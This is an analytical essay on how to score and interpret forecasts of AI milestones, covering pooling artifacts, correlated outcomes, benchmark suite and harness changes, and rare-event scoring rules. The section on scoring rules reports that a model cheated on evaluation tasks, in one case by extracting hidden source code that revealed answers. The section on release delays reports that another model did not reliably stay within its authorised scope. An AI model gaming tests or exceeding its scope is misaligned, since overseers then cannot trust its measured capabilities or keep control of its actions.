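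Each day's forecast on this planet is the share of 100 further random draws from the same island's distribution that exceed zero. These draws are unrelated to that day's temperature, so the forecast gives no information beyond the island's base rate. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and calculated the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' Brier score to that of a reference forecast. The skill score is 0 for forecasts as good as the reference and 1 for perfect ones.

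When α is zero, both islands have a base rate of 50% and the forecasts show no skill. As α increases, the pooled skill score rises even though the forecasters have learned nothing about the weather, because the reference forecast is always the pooled base rate of 50% on both islands. At α = 1, the true rates are 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasts close to these rates have an expected Brier score of 0.135, against 0.25 for the reference, which gives a skill of 46%. At α = 2, the skill would be 91%.

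The same thing happens with real weather. Hamill and Juras calculated the equitable threat score for forecasts of rain across the United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. This score measures how well forecast and observed rain overlap, after allowing for hits expected by chance. It was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, and about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group and averaged the results.

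Pooling also gives more weight to places where the event is common. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras defined the event as a temperature above 2 and made the forecasts worthless on one island and good on the other. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the threat scores were −0.002 and 0.420, and the pooled score of 0.193 was close to their average. They then made temperatures more variable on the island with good forecasts, so that the event happened there 26% of the time. That island's score rose to 0.533 and the pooled score rose to 0.499, because the island now supplied over 98% of the hits. Similarly, an era in which many AI milestones are reached can dominate the pooled score for an AI record.

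*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for Brier scores. Half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and clueless about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which looks better.

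### Two release eras

The islands translate directly into release eras. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of 100 milestones before a release and 30% to each of 100 after it, and that 2 and 30 of them happen. The forecasts match the base rate in each era. Within an era they are all the same, so they have no resolution there. Pooling gives:

- base rate = (2 + 30)/200 = 16%
- reference score = 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344
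- forecaster's score = (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70)/2 = 0.1148
- skill = 1 − 0.1148/0.1344 = 14.6%

The pooled resolution is 0.14² = 0.0196, since each era's rate lies 14 percentage points from the pooled rate. All of it comes from the difference between the eras. In general, pooled uncertainty is the average uncertainty within eras plus the variance of their base rates, and a forecaster who just states each era's base rate has a pooled resolution equal to that variance. Pooling also raises the resolution of forecasters who already have some within each era. The one who stated 5% and 45% had a resolution of 0.0256 in each era but 0.0400 in the pooled record.

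One could object that foreseeing the change from 2% to 30% is itself a skill, perhaps the most valuable one. In slides for their study, Hamill and Juras answer a related objection, that pooling only redefines the reference and the score is correct for the new one. They accept that the score can be calculated this way but advise against it, because differences in the base rate are a "lurking variable" that belongs among the predictors, and leaving them in the score makes it harder to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one.

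Their answer works well for islands, because everyone knows which island they are on. With AI, the right reference depends on what the reference forecaster could have known. If the forecaster moved to 30% after the release, when its effects were already obvious, a sensible reference forecaster would have moved too, and the skill in the second era is zero. If the forecaster had stated 30% a year earlier, when others saw no reason to depart from 2%, the fair reference for the second era is 2%. That reference would score 0.2884 there against the forecaster's 0.21, which gives the forecaster a skill of 27%. The forecaster would deserve that credit, but it would rest on one correct judgement about one release, however many milestones followed.

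The pooled reference of 16% doesn't suit either era, because no forecaster could have calculated it in the first or would have used it in the second.

There are two ways to avoid the false credit. One is to score each era separately and then average the skills, although the average can differ greatly from the pooled figure. In an example from Hamill and Juras, two locations have skills of 0 and 0.96, which average 0.48, but the pooled skill is 0.923. The other is to choose events that have the same base rate everywhere. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, a weather study from 2022, does this by forecasting whether a value will fall in the top third of past values for the same place and time of year. *GenCast* (2023) measures a weather model's skill against a single base rate for all locations, even for events such as a nearby cyclone. A forecast based only on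 where cyclones usually occur would show positive skill by that measure. Using a single base rate does not affect the ranking of models tested on the same cases, since they all share the reference.

For AI, the second remedy might mean asking whether the next model will beat the score predicted by an existing trend, instead of whether it will reach 50%. But someone worried about what a system can do at 50% still needs an answer to the original question, and Hamill and Juras concede that changing the event may not serve the researcher's purpose. They also recommend testing any scoring method by scoring a forecaster who knows only the base rates and confirming that the result is zero.

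### Would the next model's milestones belong in the sample?

People mostly check old forecasts to decide how far to trust new ones. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1979) argue that all statistical inference moves from a set of cases to a further case, and that standard methods concentrate on the data and neglect this step. This step is justified if the further case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is a judgement about the world that the table of data cannot supply.

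Lindley and Novick illustrate this with 80 patients. Half received a treatment, and 50% of those recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. Yet treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). Most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often with or without the treatment. A doctor should therefore split the data by sex and withhold the treatment. Lindley and Novick then use the same numbers for two varieties of a plant, with high yield in place of recovery and height in place of sex. Here a grower should pool the data and choose the variety that does better overall, even though it does worse among both tall and short plants, because the variety itself influences height.

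An analyst can group forecasts by release date, provided they choose the dividing dates without looking at the outcomes. If they start a new "era" when models began reaching milestones quickly, the event rates will differ between eras because of where they drew the line.

The new case may also resemble the old ones in only one respect. Lindley and Novick consider a medical test that responds to a disease the same way everywhere, used on a patient from a city where the disease is more common. The old data show how often sick people and healthy people test positive, but the chance that this patient is sick also depends on the disease's base rate in the new city, which has to come from another source.

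Forecasts could behave like that test. In the 100-milestone example from the previous section, the forecaster gave 40% to 6 of the 14 milestones that happened and to 14 of the 86 that did not. If those proportions held after a release but the base rate doubled from 14% to 28%, then by Bayes' rule, milestones given 40% would happen 51% of the time instead of 30%, and those given 5% would happen 21% of the time instead of 10%. The forecaster would still distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones as well as before, but the old reliability curve would be wrong at both points.

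### How many observations are 40 milestones?

Even when the rates are stable, a pooled record can contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose eight releases settle five milestones each, 40 in all, and the forecaster gave every milestone a 10% chance. Suppose also that outcomes from different releases are independent, while any two from the same release have a correlation of 0.5. If a particular milestone happens, the chance of any other from the same release is 55%, compared with 5% if it doesn't.

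To find the variance of an average of *m* outcomes, one adds *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances. If every pair has correlation *ρ*, the total is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be for independent outcomes. Here that factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 milestones carry the information of 40/3, or about 13, independent ones. The standard error of the observed frequency is 8.2 percentage points instead of 4.7.

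Correlation between outcomes can change the verdict on a forecaster. If none of the 40 milestones happened, someone who assumed independence would calculate a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and conclude that the 10% forecasts were too high. The true probability depends on more than the correlation. In one simple model, a single draw decides all five outcomes in a group half the time, and five separate draws decide them otherwise. A run of 40 failures then has a probability of 9.5%, which is not very surprising.

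Adding more questions about each release hardly helps. With 100 questions per release, there would be 800 in total, but they would provide less information than 16 independent questions. Adding releases would help, but only if they are not closely related to each other. Analysts seldom know the correlation, and eight releases are too few to estimate it well, so the cautious choice is to count each release as one observation, for a total of eight.

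Such correlations are not the forecaster's fault. Bröcker studies forecasts whose outcomes are known before the next forecast is due. If those forecasts are reliable given everything that came before, their errors cannot be correlated, because the forecaster would already have used any correlation to improve the next forecast. But people forecasting AI milestones keep many questions open at once and have no outcomes to learn from until the release, so even a perfect forecaster can miss on all five milestones together.

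Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in politics. If someone in September 2024 forecast what the US government would do in 2025, many of the answers depended on the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner would look excellent or terrible depending on the result, and the best performer in a large field may well be someone who gambled this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must be made at different times, so that the election is unknown in only one period. For AI milestones, this means collecting new forecasts before each of several releases.

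*ForecastBench* (2024), which tests language models on forecasting questions, uses significance tests that treat the questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the results, but finds the variety of subjects and sources somewhat reassuring. That reassurance is weaker for a set of AI milestones, since they all concern one technology.

Outcomes can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when one event rules out another. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, one for each of 100 cardinals who might become pope. Anyone who gives each cardinal 1% will be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them must win. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favourites. In a single conclave, either one of the five wins or none does, so the observed frequency will be 20% or 0%, never 10%. Questions about which company will reach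 a milestone first have the same structure.

### Splitting, pooling and partial pooling

Splitting the record by era prevents errors from cancelling and removes the false resolution, but it leaves fewer cases in each part. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling favours whichever conditions supplied the most cases, and that subsets need enough cases for reliable results. Both problems can be serious at once. Suppose milestones forecast at 10% have a true rate of 2% before a release and 18% after it, with ten independent milestones in each era. The later era's observed frequency estimates the later rate with a typical error of 12 percentage points. The pooled frequency averages 10%, which is too low for the later era, but its typical error is only 10 points. Splitting gives the better estimate of the later rate only when each era has about 17 milestones or more. For the earlier rate, splitting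 is already much better with ten.

Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each era's frequency towards the common one, and moves it furthest where there are fewest cases. A simple version adds *k* imaginary milestones to each era, which happen at the common rate:

estimate = (events + *k* × common rate)/(milestones + *k*).

The analyst chooses *k* according to how much the true rates are likely to vary between eras. If they vary a lot, *k* should be small. Suppose that 1 of 50 milestones happened before a release and 3 of 10 after it, so the common rate is 4/60, or 6.7%:

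| Method | Assumed spread of true rates (standard deviation) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate eras | no limit | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| *k* = 2 | 14 points | 2.2% | 26.1% |
| *k* = 20 | 5 points | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| *k* = 200 | 2 points | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Full pooling | none | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The estimate for the earlier era changes by less than five points from top to bottom. The estimate for the later era, which matters more to anyone using the forecasts now, ranges from 30% to 6.7%. With many eras, the analyst could estimate the spread between them from the data, but two eras give only one difference, so the answer depends mostly on the spread the analyst assumes. Clustering further weakens the later era's evidence. If two models settled five of its ten milestones each, with a correlation of 0.5 between milestones settled by the same model, the ten would count as about 3.3 independent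 milestones, and with *k* = 20 the estimate would fall from 14.4% to 10%.

For an era that has not begun, partial pooling gives the common rate, with a margin of error that includes the spread between eras. This margin reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one from full pooling. But partial pooling treats the eras as exchangeable, as if the next were no more likely to resemble the latest one than the first. If each release makes milestones easier, the common rate will be too low for the next era, and it would be better to shrink the estimates towards a trend. Estimating a trend requires data from more eras than estimating an average does, and some idea of what a release changes.

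## What changes when a new model is released

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It measures or estimates how long each task in a suite of mostly software tasks takes a skilled person, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

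In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it repeated the analysis with a new suite, and the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days. Faster progress is only part of the reason for the shorter figure, as the doubling times that METR (2026) published for both suites show:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
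|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the old suite, the growth rate is 1.9 doublings a year over the full period and 3.4 from 2024 onward. Switching to the new suite, which also changes a few of the models, raises the rate from 2024 onward to 4.1. So about a third of the apparent speed-up from 1.9 to 4.1 came from the change of suite. The new suite's figure for growth since 2019 uses old values for models from before 2023.

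Steady gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, are compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon measured in hours, even though they seem less dramatic. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, and an internal OpenAI version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4 points.

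METR changed its suite again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This doubling time is longer than 89 days, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the new suite's tasks are much longer and more open-ended.

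Progress also depends on the kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam estimates that on real work inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure, which he adjusted upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, is one thirty-third of what the benchmarks suggest. Yet OpenAI's agents have improved on this work too, and their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Staff may, however, have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

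### One trend or a break

A new release can continue an existing trend or break from it. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, "on-trend". A forecaster who expects the trend to continue can extend the old line to the next release, but the line no longer applies after a break. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It warned that few benchmarks cover enough releases to study this, and that the acceleration may be smaller outside programming and mathematics.

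The best evidence for a more recent break comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot fully check this reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

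The same rise has other possible explanations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with the frontier, and he cites economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the rest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. That explanation is hard to sustain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but it is much less clear that the whole frontier did so after October 2025, since a company that is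 catching up can accelerate while the leaders keep their old pace.

Few releases make such a break hard to test. Suppose releases come every three months, and each measured horizon scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. This is realistic, as METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 75 to 350 minutes, implies slightly more. If *σ* is the scatter and *t* the release date in years, the fitted growth rate has a standard error of

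*σ* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)².

With three releases, the standard error of the estimated rate of progress is 0.5/√0.125 = 1.4 doublings a year. For the difference in rates between three releases before the supposed break and three after it, the standard error is 2.0, so a real change from two doublings a year to four would equal only one standard error. With five releases on each side, the standard error falls to 0.89 and the same change would probably be noticeable, but collecting ten releases takes more than two years, and the rate could change again in that time.

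It is harder to tell whether the trend has changed right after the supposed break. A single high score could reflect a one-time jump, a faster trend or luck. With two scores, a new trend line fits both exactly, which leaves no data to test it.

A forecaster with a deadline can't wait for the test. If the best horizon today is 12 hours and the milestone is 48 hours within six months, the horizon has to double twice in that time. It would meet the deadline at the 89-day rate (178 days), but not at the rate reported in November (about 220 days) or the long-run rate (392 days).

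### A new set of tasks

For its January suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new suite lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. A question on whether GPT-5 had a three-hour horizon would therefore resolve "no" under the old suite and "yes" under the new one.

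METR also changed the software that runs the tests. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's measured horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of these changes could be chance, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, scored significantly higher with the old software.

Forecasters could convert an old threshold into a new one if the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Costa (2026) tested this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* by plotting the logarithm of the new horizon against that of the old for seven systems that METR had measured on both suites. A constant factor would give a slope of 1, but the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). By this estimate, a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of 109 days becomes about 90. METR's figure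 of 89 days is close, but it comes from largely the same measurements, so it does not independently confirm the slope.

Seven systems are a weak basis for a conversion rule. Costa calculates that his test had a 63% chance of detecting a departure as large as the one he found, and that detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 systems. His method also assumes that METR measured the old horizons without error. The audit is a single-author preprint based on a hand-picked set of 62 systems and public evidence up to 12 August 2026.

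Two old models may account for much of the slope. METR's announcement lists both horizons for seven models, and a straight line through their logarithms has a slope of 1.26. Without the two early versions of GPT-4, whose horizons were under ten minutes, the slope drops to 1.03. The other five models are consistent with slopes from about 0.6 to 1.5, a range too wide to establish a constant factor, which would mean a slope of 1. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but that check can miss the effect of two similar models that tilt the line the same way. There is not yet a reliable conversion for today's models, which have horizons of many hours.

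Other benchmarks have similar problems. Costa compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with those on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two was 0.976 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and 1.312 on ordinary percentages. Whether the change of test looks harmless can therefore depend on which scale an analyst uses. METR supplied 73% of the quantitative observations in Costa's record, so if it misjudged how long people need for its longest tasks, the error would affect many models at once.

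Errors in the human task times affect estimated growth rates less than they affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than four months of progress, enough to change whether many milestones are reached before a deadline.

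### When the rules decide the outcome

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 24-hour milestone |
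|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | not reached |
| left out | 71 hours | reached |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | reached |

METR's standard rule is to count them as failures, so a question that referred to METR's usual method would settle "no". A forecaster who had given 30% would have a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.49 under either of the other rules. METR considered none of the three values robust. Even the lowest has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour threshold.

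The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must discover the rules and the goal. Its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, so a 90% milestone would have been reached only under the Provider Adapter harness.

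Even when the harness is specified, whether a model reaches a 50% milestone can depend on reasoning effort. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort and 38.6% at medium effort. A $25,000 spending limit would have left only the higher scores, because every Provider Adapter run cost less than $24,000 and every Standard run, all of which scored lower, cost more than $26,000.

Comparisons between releases can mislead when the models were tested under different harnesses. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had been tested under the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score had tripled when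 the company turned on two settings. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, so a question that asks only for "the top score on ARC-AGI-3" is ambiguous.

### Forecasters change too

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The next month she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. If she revises them, the new forecasts will use information the January ones lacked, so the January forecasts' record won't show how good the revised ones are.

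A forecaster can put new data into an old method or change the method, and changing the method usually matters more. Suppose that in late 2025 someone wanted to know when the horizon would reach 160 hours, roughly a working month. If they started from the old suite's value for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, and assumed a doubling every 196 days, they would get 990 days. With the new suite's value of 320 minutes, they would get 961 days. If they also counted only releases since 2024 and so used a doubling time of 89 days, they would get 435 days.

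Modellers do make such changes. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and Naam notes that its leaders have since updated their forecasts. Their Q1 2026 update, from April, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, shorter than the seven months in METR's original paper. At that rate, the horizon in the example above would reach 160 hours in about 20 to 22 months. If it reached 160 hours on that schedule, the result would support the revised method but would be little evidence for a forecast the same people had made with a different method.

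The median forecast of a group of experts can move when members leave or join, even if nobody changes their mind. A release can also affect many forecasters at once. According to thezvi, METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If people who used to disagree now rely on the same report, they are more likely to be wrong together.

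### Capabilities before release

Developers decide whether and when to release a model, so a capability can exist for months before it settles any public question. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Rodriguez describes them in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as better than any model the public has seen. If the first passed a threshold in July, a question about publicly available models with a deadline at the end of September would still have settled "no".

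Safety concerns can also delay a release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by late November. A forecaster who correctly judged what OpenAI could build by October might still have been wrong about what it would release.

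The probability of a public milestone is the probability that a company will have a capable enough model by the deadline, multiplied by the probability that it then releases the model in time for testing. If these are 60% and 70%, the milestone has a 42% chance. If a safety incident cuts the second probability to 40%, the milestone's chance falls to 24%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

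Changes in the delay between training and release can also distort trends. If every model came out three months after training, release dates would still give the correct growth rate. But if the delay grew from one month to four over a year, twelve months of progress would be spread over fifteen months of releases, and the measured growth rate would be a fifth too low.

Testing adds further delay. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model only some time after release, or not at all. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. These tasks helped assess how much the model might speed up AI research, but answering a question about its time horizon on the January suite would require a different test.

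### What a question should fix in advance

Consider a question that opens in December 2026: "Will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours for a model released to the public by 30 June 2027?" It has a number and a date, but much is still missing. The question also needs to state:

- **Version:** the task suite of November 2026, and whether a later suite may replace it.
- **Harness:** METR's standard software, or the best result under any software the developer supplies.
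- **Budget:** the most that a run may spend, the reasoning effort, and the number of attempts at each task.
- **Cheating:** whether detected attempts count as failures, and who decides what is cheating.
- **Unreleased models:** whether they count, and if so, whether the relevant date is when training finished or when someone tested the model.

Forecasters must also decide which published number counts. METR later cut one GPT-4 estimate by more than half, so forecasters should specify whether the first or latest value settles the question, and whether the point estimate is enough when its interval extends below 100 hours.

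Cancelling a question because METR never tested the leading model can bias the record. METR might skip a model because its tasks had become too easy, which is most likely when the model's horizon is high. The cancelled questions would then include unusually many events that happened. Counting an untested model as "no" avoids cancellation but treats a missing measurement as evidence of slow progress. It is better to name a second tester in advance, with its own suite and threshold, and resolve the question as "no" by default only if neither tester reports by a stated date.

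For unreleased models, a forecast question should set separate dates for when the capability must exist and when evidence of it must appear. METR's report on models trained between July and October came out on 5 November. A question about what existed on 30 September could accept evidence published within the following six months, though it would still miss models that remained secret.

Costa also wants forecasters to specify the tools a model may use, who judges its answers, and how to link an old benchmark to its replacement. These rules make a question easier to settle, but they can make it less relevant to what people want to know. Someone who wants to compare companies might prefer ARC Prize's Standard harness, while someone worried about what a model can do at its best might prefer the Provider Adapter. Asking both questions before the release would be better than choosing a harness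 after seeing the scores.

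## How scores behave when events are rare

Even when a question is carefully worded, its outcome reveals little about whether a forecast of 1% was right, because the milestone will probably not happen whether its true probability was 1% or 0.1%. Suppose many milestones each have a true probability of 1%, and three forecasters assign 0.1%, 1% and 5% to each. The first understates the probability tenfold and the third overstates it fivefold.

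The second forecaster is right but still expects some penalty, because nobody can know which milestones will happen. It is 0.0099 per question under the Brier score and 0.0560 under the log score. The other two expect to pay more. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected extra Brier penalty is (*q* − *p*)², as before. The expected extra log penalty is the relative entropy,

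*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0247 |

Under the Brier score, the tenfold underestimate adds only a twentieth as much to the penalty as the fivefold overestimate. The extra penalty depends on the distance from the true probability in percentage points, which is 0.9 for the first forecaster and 4 for the third. An underestimate of a 1% chance can be off by at most one point, so even a forecast of 0% would add only 0.0001, about 1% of the unavoidable penalty. A forecast of 5% for events with a 50% chance is also a tenfold underestimate, but its extra penalty is 2,500 times as large as the first forecaster's.

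The log score depends much more than the Brier score on the ratio between the forecast and true probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains this difference through curvature. For small errors, the extra penalty is about half the squared error times a factor, which is always 2 under the Brier score and 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) under the log score. The log score's factor is therefore 4 for an event with a 50% chance and about 101 for one with a 1% chance.

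### How many questions it takes

These are expected penalties, and luck can easily hide them in a real record. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the formulas for working out how easily. Let *d*₁ be the difference between two forecasters' penalties if the event happens, and *d*₀ the difference if it does not. For one question, the difference has

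- mean: *d*₀ + *p*(*d*₁ − *d*₀)
- standard deviation: |*d*₁ − *d*₀| √(*p*(1 − *p*))

For the forecasters who state 0.1% and 1%, the Brier values are *d*₁ = 0.0179 and *d*₀ = −0.0001. The mean is 0.000081 and the standard deviation is 0.00179, which is 22 times as large. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors when *n* = (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)², or about 2,000. Under the log score it takes about 1,100. The same calculation gives the number of questions for other pairs:

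| True probability, stated by one forecaster | Stated by the other | Questions, Brier | Questions, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 180 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 200 | 470 |
| 50% | 60% | 400 | 390 |

MacKay works through the Brier figure in the last row and notes that the worse forecaster would still win about 2% of the time after 400 questions. The figures in the two middle rows are rough because samples of that size are likely to contain too few events for a good normal approximation.

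The log score needs fewer questions than the Brier score in the first row and more in the next two, although both use the same information. When each forecaster gives a single probability for every milestone, both scores depend on the outcomes only through the number of events, but their break-even points differ. Forecasters who state 0.1% and 1% tie under the Brier score when 0.55% of the milestones happen, halfway between their forecasts, and under the log score when 0.39% happen. If one milestone in 200 happens (0.5%), the 0.1% forecaster has the better Brier score and the 1% forecaster has the better log score. The log score's lower break-even point makes it easier to detect a forecaster who understates a rare risk and harder to detect one who overstates it.

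These numbers assume independent questions. If each model release settled five milestones with a correlation of 0.5 between them, as in the earlier example of 40 milestones, the number of questions needed would rise from 2,000 to about 6,000, from nearly 1,200 releases. No record of AI forecasts will be nearly that large, so nobody will learn from scores alone whether a forecaster's "0.1%" should have been "1%".

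### When nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster's list contains 30 independent milestones and none of them happens. One way to summarise this result is to find the highest probability that remains plausible. If every milestone had probability *u*, the chance of no events would be (1 − *u*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%,

which is the 95% upper limit. For longer lists, 3 divided by the number of questions is a good approximation. Serafini and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% on each side and would put the limit at 11.6%.

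If a 5% forecast were right, 30 questions would produce no events about 21% of the time, so seeing none doesn't refute it. Lowering the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate to 1% takes 299 questions with no events, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The scores will still rank the three forecasters. With a true probability of 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 milestones happens and a 26% chance that at least one does. The average scores are:

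| Stated probability | Brier, no events | Brier, one event | Log, no events | Log, one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.03327 | 0.0010 | 0.2312 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.03277 | 0.0101 | 0.1632 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.03250 | 0.0513 | 0.1494 |

The forecaster who is right cannot get the best score in this test. If no milestones happen, the lowest forecast scores best, and a forecast of 0% would have scored even better. If one happens, the observed frequency is 3.3% and the 5% forecaster scores best, and further events would only increase that forecaster's lead.

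A likelihood ratio better shows how little evidence a record without events provides. Thirty questions without an event are only 1.3 times as probable when the true probability per question is 0.1% as when it is 1%. A single event would outweigh them, since it is ten times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%.

### Forecasts of 0%

When a forecaster gives an event a 0% probability and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and the log score is infinite. Their average log score is then infinite too, however well they do on other questions. MacKay saw this in his York mathematics department's football prediction tournaments. After the department switched to log scores, some players put 100% on one result near the end of a tournament and finished with an infinite penalty.

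*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which used data from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, found that forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were "not uncommon", and notes that an analyst would have to adjust them before using a log score. Analysts usually do this with a cap. For example, a cap at 0.1% raises every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers every forecast above 99.9% to 99.9%.

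The choice of cap can decide who wins. Suppose one forecaster states 0% for 200 milestones, another states 5% for all of them, and two happen. The second forecaster's average log score is 0.081. The first forecaster's score depends on the cap:

| Cap | Average log score of the 0% forecaster | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.092 | 5% |
| none | infinite | 5% |

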